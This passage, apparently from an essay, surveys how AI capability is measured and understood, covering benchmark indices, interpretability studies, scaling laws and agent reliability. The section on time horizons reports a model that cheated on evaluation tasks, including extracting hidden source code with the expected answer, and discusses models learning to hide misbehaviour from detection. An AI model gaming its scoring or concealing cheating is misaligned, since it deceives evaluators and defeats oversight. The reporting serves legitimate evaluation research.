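where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and gives 50% when C equals D.

For example, an easy benchmark might have D = 1 and a hard one D = 3, both with α = 2. One model is tested only on the easy benchmark and scores 88%, which puts its capability at 2. Another is tested only on the hard one and scores 27%, which puts its capability at 2.5, so it is more capable despite its lower score. The difficulties come from the scores of other models tested on both benchmarks. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the known ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.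 Epoch AI then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. Their formula fits quite well, accounting for about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But the index cannot be evidence that models have only one ability, because the formula assumes it.

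A single score also hides what a model is good at. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Even a general score covers only what its benchmarks test. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. A model that became much better at breaking into computers, and at nothing else, would therefore score hardly any higher on the general index.

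### When models change places

Since every curve in the formula rises with capability, all benchmarks should rank models in the same order, apart from chance. If one model is reliably better at mathematics and another at programming, no pair of capability scores can fit both results.

Reversals like this do occur. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models broadly showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software has lasted through most generations. Its weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores.

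Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the same difference as a second component. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and every benchmark that contributes much to it has a positive weight. The second gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates software over many steps, and negative weight to video and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author's looked at the list and said "it's Claude". The second component is only borderline statistically significant, but it is probably more than noise because it matches what people generally think Anthropic has been trying to build.

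Krakauer looks for further dimensions by subtracting the first component from each model's scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks then become negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the general factor masked specialised abilities that trade off against each other, but most of the effect is arithmetic. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and the average correlation must be close to −1/4 even if nothing trades off. The pairs that stay positive are more interesting. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs. Krakauer also reports that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but the second figure comes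 from only four models.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. If capabilities follow a bell curve, about 23% of model pairs would switch order between two benchmarks with that correlation. Reversals must be more common among close rivals, because some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank GPT-2 below Claude Opus 4.5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection therefore matters a lot when comparing two leading models released in the same month, because a different choice of benchmarks can easily change which one ranks higher, but it matters little when the models are several years apart.

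### Profiles instead of a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) assesses separate abilities instead. It defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has *g* at the top and about 16 broad abilities below it, including fluid reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and visual processing.

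A profile can show a weakness that all models share, which factor analysis always misses. If no current model could remember anything from one day to the next, they would all score zero on a test of that ability. A profile would show the zero, but because the scores would not vary, the test could not affect any factor, however serious the weakness was. Factor analysis also depends on which tests exist. Ilić and Gignac noted that researchers had no consistently used tests of memory span for language models and did not compare them on processing speed, so their general factor could not include either.

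However, the list of human abilities may not describe how AI abilities group together. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac could not get an acceptable fit when they sorted their tests into human categories, and that reading and specialist knowledge formed a single factor. Burnell and colleagues found that two tests of deductive reasoning were only weakly related to their reasoning factor. It is therefore safer to treat a profile based on human abilities as a list of things people want an AI to do than as a list of its parts.

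### A shared ability or a shared history?

Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would correlate strongly, and the first principal component would mostly reflect age. Similarly, later and larger AI models tend to be better at everything, which produces a general factor in their test scores whether or not they have a general ability.

Researchers can try to remove these effects, as psychologists do when they compare children of the same age. Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns controlled for model size, measured by the number of adjustable values in the network, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the pattern remains, but neither adjustment removes all the shared history. Two models of the same size can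 differ enormously in the amount and quality of their training data. Developers also train their models on overlapping internet text and tune them for the same well-known benchmarks.

The adjustments may also remove too much. If larger models do better on every test because size gives them more of some general ability, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts part of that ability.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven results as slight evidence for the contingent one, since a company that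 concentrated on programming did not get outstanding mathematics as a by-product. Another hint comes from Burnell and colleagues' study of 29 models, in which those trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. That could not happen if one ability governed both. But the models differed in many other ways, so the training may not have been the cause.

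Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not practised, to see whether the results still follow the general factor. Outsiders would find this difficult because they don't know what the models saw in training. A developer could do a better experiment by training copies of one model on different narrow skills and testing each copy on everything else. If nothing else improved, that would favour the contingent world. If unrelated scores rose immediately, that would favour a common ability, or at least a common process that many tests need, such as following instructions. If they rose only after further general training, with the new skill helping the model learn others, that would look more like mutualism. Developers already spend heavily on specialised training data, which suggests they do not expect general improvement to be enough, though Epoch AI points out that the specialised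 training might itself be producing wide gains.

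## What is found when trained networks are taken apart?

Very different mechanisms can produce the same test scores, but researchers can examine an artificial network's mechanisms directly. Direct access does not guarantee understanding, as Jonas and Kording found when they studied a microprocessor.

Researchers call the study of a trained network's inner workings mechanistic interpretability. People have to investigate networks they built because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

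### Features, circuits and weights

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by stored values called weights and passes the results to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, while the numbers passing through the network, called its activity, change with every input.

A neuron is one position in a layer of a network. About ten years ago, researchers found single neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now usually look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the layer's activity, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, and it represents something such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. A layer can have more features than neurons as long as only a few features are active at a time.

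A circuit is a set of features linked into a procedure. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises rectangles. Some parts might detect edges, others might use the edges to detect right angles, and a last part might check that there are four. A full explanation includes both the procedure and where in the network each step happens.

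Features and circuits both describe a network's activity. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing up its weights instead. They look for components that add up to the network's weights, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any one input. Such a component would be part of the network's mechanism, not just something the network represents, but the method was first tried on very small networks.

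### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on the activity of another network. The idea comes from decades of work on sparse coding, which is closely related to the efficient coding theory that Friston tried to incorporate into his own.

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons but represents three features. Their directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866) and C = (−0.5, −0.866), which are 120 degrees apart. On some input, the two neurons have activity (−1, 1.732). The autoencoder then does three things:

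- It compares the activity with each direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. This gives −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C.
- It replaces negative results with zero, which leaves 0, 2 and 0. These are the strengths of the features.
- It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up. Twice B is (−1, 1.732), so it has rebuilt the original activity from one feature.

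In general, for activity *x*, the strengths *f* and the rebuilt activity *x̂* are

f = max(0, Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Df + d

where the columns of D are the feature directions. Nobody supplies these directions. A computer finds W, D, b and d by making the following quantity as small as possible over a huge number of examples:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of weights.

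The penalty can also favour features that combine two concepts. Suppose A means "red" and B means "triangle", and both have a strength of 1. The activity is then (0.5, 0.866) and the penalty is 2λ. If the autoencoder had a fourth direction pointing the same way as this activity, it could represent the activity with a single strength of 1, and the penalty would be only λ. An autoencoder with spare directions may therefore learn a feature for red triangles, even if the original network handles colour and shape separately.

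Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found problems of this sort in real language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They first inserted features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same activity. Some of these features replaced ones that the smaller autoencoder already had, but others improved its reconstruction, so it must have missed something. They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions themselves and found that these divided further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small autoencoders therefore leave things out, large ones contain features that are not basic, and no size in between is known to avoid both problems.

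### Adding on a clock

One of the most thorough explanations of a trained network is of a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

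The network's procedure is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network represents each number as a point on a circle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are 0 and −1 for the first number, and −0.866 and 0.5 for the second. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

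cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

The wrong answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87, close to the right answer's score of 1. With 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network widens the gap by using several circles, each with a different angle between neighbouring numbers. For example, on a second clock with 150 degrees to the hour, 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The main network in the study used five circles.

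Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this:

- The weights that turn numbers into activity were concentrated at six frequencies (each frequency corresponds to one circle), and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them.
- In the directions that the output reads from, the activity matched the cosine or sine of the sum closely, accounting for between 93% and 98% of the variance.
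- A weighted sum of just five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the final scores, and using it in place of the real scores reduced the error on unseen pairs.
- Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

This understanding also explained grokking, the name researchers give to a delayed jump in performance during training. The network memorised its examples early on and did badly on other pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it became almost perfect on the other pairs. The trigonometric machinery had been growing steadily for some time before this sudden improvement in the test results, which came when training removed the memorised answers.

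In the same year, Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can also learn a different procedure for the same task, which they called the pizza. They called the procedure above the clock. A pizza network also puts numbers on circles, but it starts by averaging the points for the two numbers being added. For 9 and 5, the average is (−0.433, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees, halfway between 270 and 150. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so the answer is again 2.

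The pizza procedure works less well when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then too close to the centre to indicate a direction clearly. For those pairs, the network relies on its other circles. Its scores therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are, unlike those of a network using the clock procedure. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two procedures apart. They found that small changes to a network's design or its random starting weights could determine which procedure it learned, and that some networks ran several procedures in parallel.

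So even for simple arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell which procedure a network uses from the task and the training data alone. But both procedures use circles, several frequencies and a final score for each answer, so whether the networks learned "the same thing" depends on how much detail is compared.

### One network, thousands of explanations

The clock and the pizza are different procedures used by different networks, and researchers found a test that distinguishes them. Méloux and colleagues looked for a more troubling case, in which several incompatible explanations of a single network all pass the usual tests.

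Researchers trained tiny networks to compute logical functions such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute exclusive-or in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that the two are not both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

One network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each, small enough for researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that could each compute exclusive-or perfectly without the rest of the network. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logical operations in 535.8 different ways on average, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also took two candidate procedures for computing exclusive-or and searched for neurons whose activity matched the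 steps. To test each match, they changed the neurons' activity and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true, and 2 when both are true. If a researcher counts activity above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "or", but with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "and". Both descriptions fit its activity on all four possible inputs.

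Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting with procedures rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals probably overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same procedure in different neurons, which means many of the 45,500 may describe the same computation. The task also has only four inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. When the researchers trained networks to do several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. By comparison, the addition network had 12,769 inputs and a much more distinctive pattern to explain.

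But we have no good reason yet to assume that the problem disappears in large models. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced what those layers did.

### Does it matter which explanation is right?

We could reply that an explanation only has to be useful. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists can switch between them. Similarly, Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size of an autoencoder to suit the job. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is thinking about science might prefer the feature for scientists, while someone who wants to find what it knows about Einstein needs the narrower one.

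This is a good reply as long as the explanations give the same answers in the cases people care about. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations do so in every case, but the two descriptions of the neuron give opposite answers for an activity of 1.2, which a slightly noisy input could produce. Anyone who relies on an explanation to predict what a network will do in a new situation needs some reason to choose one explanation over the other.

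The simplest criterion for choosing between explanations is to prefer the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that this could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one because it uses one more neuron. They think it would help if an explanation had to cover all of the network's internal states, and if a component could be left out only when shown to have no effect on the behaviour. They also favour a proposal by Vilas and colleagues, based on cognitive neuroscience, to test an explanation at several levels and by several independent criteria. The study of modular addition comes fairly close to this, because the network's weights, its activity and the effects of removing parts of it all supported the same procedure.

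They accept that even these criteria may not leave a single winner.

### Do different networks learn the same thing?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge, because the models learn from different samples of the same world. For example, photographs of dogs and text about dogs both reflect what dogs are like. If this is right, understanding one network may help researchers understand others.

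Researchers tested whether different models represent things in similar ways. They gave two models the same set of items and, for each item, listed the others that each model represented most similarly to it. The score is the share of items that the two lists have in common. Among vision models, those that could do more tasks scored as more alike. More surprisingly, language models that did better on language tasks also scored as more similar to vision models, when the language models received captions and the vision models received the matching pictures.

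The highest score between language and vision models was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. With lists of ten neighbours, that would be one or two in common. This may be well above chance, but most of each list doesn't match, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the mismatch was noise or a real difference.

Later tests have given mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between the representations of different text models without any matched examples to learn from, which would be very hard if the representations were not arranged in similar ways. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that the usual measures can by themselves make larger networks look more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement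 disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, including between language and vision.

Shared neighbours could help a researcher find a concept in a new model by starting from related concepts in an old one. But sharing neighbours is a much weaker similarity than sharing a mechanism. A clock network and a pizza network can place the same numbers in the same order around a circle and still add them differently.

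### A shared workspace inside one model

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* reported a different kind of common structure, within a single model. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes outside awareness, and that a little of their information enters a shared workspace that they can all read. The paper gives the example of a reader who does not notice the circuits adjusting her posture but can describe an image that comes to mind.

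Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the chance of the model producing each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to pick out a general readiness to say a word rather than effects specific to one sentence. This gave them a direction for every word. The workspace consists of activity that can be formed by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

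The researchers searched for representations that affect what a model says, so it is not surprising that they found some. But the model also uses these representations to work things out silently, which was not built into the search. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

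Many different procedures in a model can read the same direction. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model's answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent changed. But across 16 types of question, the swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked well for countries and badly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or its working representation of them does not match the words.

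The workspace accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's representation into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. The inside part had 6 or 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part at the same strength did so in 5%.

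The model also does a great deal without the workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Suppressing most of the workspace ruined the model's answers to questions with unstated intermediate steps but hardly affected its ability to classify text or answer multiple-choice questions.

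This evidence supports both sides of the dispute. The model has something like a common language that many of its procedures use, and nobody designed it. But most of the model's activity lies outside this workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found clearly separate modules there. They also do not know what causes a concept to enter the workspace, or how the model combines the concepts in it. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related.

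They invited outside experts to respond. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of the addition study, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core claims in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He found the case for some kind of workspace compelling but suspected that some finer details would not generalise between models. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, call the finding a landmark. But they point out that the model's workspace consists of directions in ordinary units that also carry everything else, whereas their theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections. Researchers can identify and change what is in a language model's workspace, but they could not remove it as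 a separate part because it shares its units with the rest of the model's processing.

### Good answers from fragmented insides

Kumar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can give perfect answers and still be badly organised inside. They compared small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by taking the position of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the others by the standard method to draw the same pictures.

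The two networks produced almost identical images but were organized differently inside. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth or make one eye wink, so the network represented those parts of the face in an orderly way. Changing weights in the conventionally trained network mostly distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in separate pieces, and entangled because the network mixes unrelated things together.

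This clearly shows that a network can produce good output without being sensibly organised, but it is weaker evidence about large models. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing the fact that mouths open. A model trained on much of the internet might save capacity by representing each regularity once, because the same regularities recur in its data in many forms. The Picbreeder networks also had an unusual history, since people had selected their ancestors for many different pictures. Kumar and colleagues offer their account of large models as a hypothesis.

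Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reaches a similar view from philosophy. He says a system understands a property of a subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects reliably to the subject and supports good predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system that only memorises its examples has none. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often understand in this sense. But their knowledge tends to consist of fragments that each work locally, in terms that do not match the subject's natural variables, rather than a few principles they can use everywhere. He calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis.

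Part of his explanation is how common networks represent a curve. Many of them can only join flat pieces, so they approximate a smooth curve with many short straight lines. For example, a network might learn the squares of numbers between 0 and 3 by drawing straight lines through 0, 1, 4 and 9. At 2.5 it gives 6.5, close to the true 6.25. If it extends the last line, it gives 44 for the square of 10, which is 100. The network has captured a real pattern and predicts well between 0 and 3, but it has not learned the rule that squaring a number means multiplying it by itself.

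Flat pieces do not always lead to fragmentation, though. The addition network used the same kind of neuron, and its pieces formed a procedure that worked for nearly every pair it had never seen. But training also pushed it strongly to drop its memorised answers, and Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without that pressure. A large language model could easily have learned some subjects this way and others as a patchwork, and its test scores might be equally good for both in the range people usually check.

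## What must be known about a system to predict it and to control it?

A network's average score can be very regular even when its knowledge is patchy, but the average may be little help to someone who needs the network to do one particular job. Suppose that two AI agents (models that act through software tools) each complete 80% of a set of ten tasks on average. The first always completes the same eight tasks and fails the other two, so its user soon learns which two to do herself. The second has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Its user can't know in advance which tasks will fail, and the chance that it completes a given task five times in a row is only about one in three.

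In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by running each task several times. An agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it completes the task. The consistent agent scores 1 on every task, and the erratic one scores 0.36.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general tasks such as web research and on simulated customer service for an airline. The newer models were much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. Many models also did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

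The models did improve at calibration, which means that when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But good calibration isn't enough to identify failures. If the erratic agent always reported 80% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but it would report the same confidence for its successes and its failures. On the general tasks, the newer models were not noticeably better at separating the two, and some of the most recent were worse.

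These results come from only two benchmarks, each run with one set of tools, and one benchmark has just 26 tasks. They are also weak evidence about rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time might cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes agents' failures as mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic. Short tests can easily miss the catastrophic ones. If an agent does something terrible once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 44% chance that it won't happen in 825 independent attempts (165 tasks, five times each).

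### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known predictions about AI are about averages. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so loss is surprise in Friston's sense, measured on text. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as models grow. In its simplest form, this scaling law is

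L = cN^(−α)

where N is the number of weights, and c and α are constants that researchers estimate from trained models. There are similar laws for the amount of training data and computing power.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an α of about 0.083 for six models in the Pythia family. At that rate, doubling a model's size removes about 5.6% of its loss, and halving the loss requires a model more than 4,000 times as large. They left the seventh and largest model out of the estimate because it did not fit the curve.

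A developer can use such a law to forecast the loss of an expensive model from the losses of cheaper ones, but usually cares more about what the model will be able to do, which is harder to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the other tasks, scores got worse, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly rose. Details of the experiment also mattered. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study, but rose and fell in another that gave the models fewer answers to choose from and differed in other small ways.

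*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models with the same training data and the same loss have much the same abilities, even when they differ in size and design. The two findings are compatible. A developer can work out what a new model will probably be able to do if someone has already tested a model with the same loss and training data. Neither finding does much to help predict abilities at a loss that nobody has reached, which is the case people most want to know about. Lourie and colleagues think that better methods may eventually make these forecasts reliable, but their evidence comes from two earlier projects, which may share biases.

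### One law from many skills

Michaud and colleagues showed how a smooth scaling law could come from a network learning many separate skills, which they call quanta, rather than from one thing growing inside it. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

For example, let skill number k come up in text with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and let each skill remove the same amount of loss every time it comes up. The frequencies have to add up to 1. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to about 1.645, skill k has a frequency of 1/(1.645k²). After the network has learned n skills, the share of the removable loss that remains is the total frequency of all the skills it lacks:

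| Skills learned | Removable loss remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

Except at the first step, learning ten times as many skills cuts the loss to about a tenth, which is a power law with α = 1. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, loss follows the same law as the network grows. The data needed grows faster than the number of skills. The tenth skill comes up about once in 164 samples of text and the hundredth once in 16,400. A network that needs 100 examples to learn a skill would need 16,400 samples to learn the tenth and 1.6 million to learn the hundredth.

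Nobody can tell from the curve what the hundred-and-first skill is. Learning it would remove only 0.006% of the original removable loss, which most people wouldn't notice, but they would probably care a great deal if the skill were a way of breaking into computers.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one the network had to compute whether the number of 1s among three particular digits was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned each one rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

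The results for real language are less tidy. As the Pythia models got larger, their loss on a typical word improved at several sizes instead of falling once, so the theory has to assume that most words depend on several skills. The researchers also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to depend on the same weights, such as predictions that continued a sequence of numbers. From largest to smallest, the groups' sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the theory predicted. The measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2, so it agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it.

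They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and they accept that learning may really be gradual. Later work has kept some parts of the theory and changed others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training time. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes rival accounts in which the order of learning depends on which skills prepare the way for others. It also cites Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who found that the average loss had hidden sudden improvements on particular groups of examples.

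People who look inside a network may get some warning of even a sudden improvement. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built the internal features they needed before abruptly mastering the whole task, much as the addition network did before its test results jumped.

Whether or not the details are right, a regular law for a whole system can come from a thousand unrelated parts, just as ten unrelated processes could produce a general factor. Scaling laws are therefore poor evidence that intelligence has one principle. But someone who knew the parts could forecast more than someone who knew only the law. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when models will acquire a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text.

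### Three horizons for one model

A forecast also depends on what people decide to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

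| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The other two estimates differ because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure estimates the length of tasks the model will complete as asked, while counting it as success estimates the length of tasks it can get the scoring system to pass. Neither quite measures ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. More tests of the same kind would narrow the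 intervals, but someone would still have to choose what to measure.

METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Their agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The model's misbehaviour was open, which reassured METR somewhat because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A record of good behaviour is consistent with both an honest model and one that hides its cheating, and the two could act very differently when nobody is checking.

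### Predicting people without explaining them

Psychologists have been arguing about a similar gap between prediction and understanding. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychological experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments in ordinary language, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices.

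They then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. It did better than existing psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for the psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These losses mean that the models typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively. Centaur also did well when an experiment had a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) and on logical reasoning, which was not in its training data.

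A simple rule can predict someone's next choice from their earlier ones without reproducing how they behave. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which one of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. People notice the swap and switch options after a few rounds. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right nearly every time, but a simulated person who followed it would never switch.

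When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own choices in this task, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. They compared it here with a standard learning model, not with people. Binz and colleagues had already run this kind of test on a different task and found that Centaur scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not match people on other features of behaviour in that task. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) reports that models like the more recent versions of Centaur often produce data that is hard to tell from human behaviour, so this weakness may be temporary.

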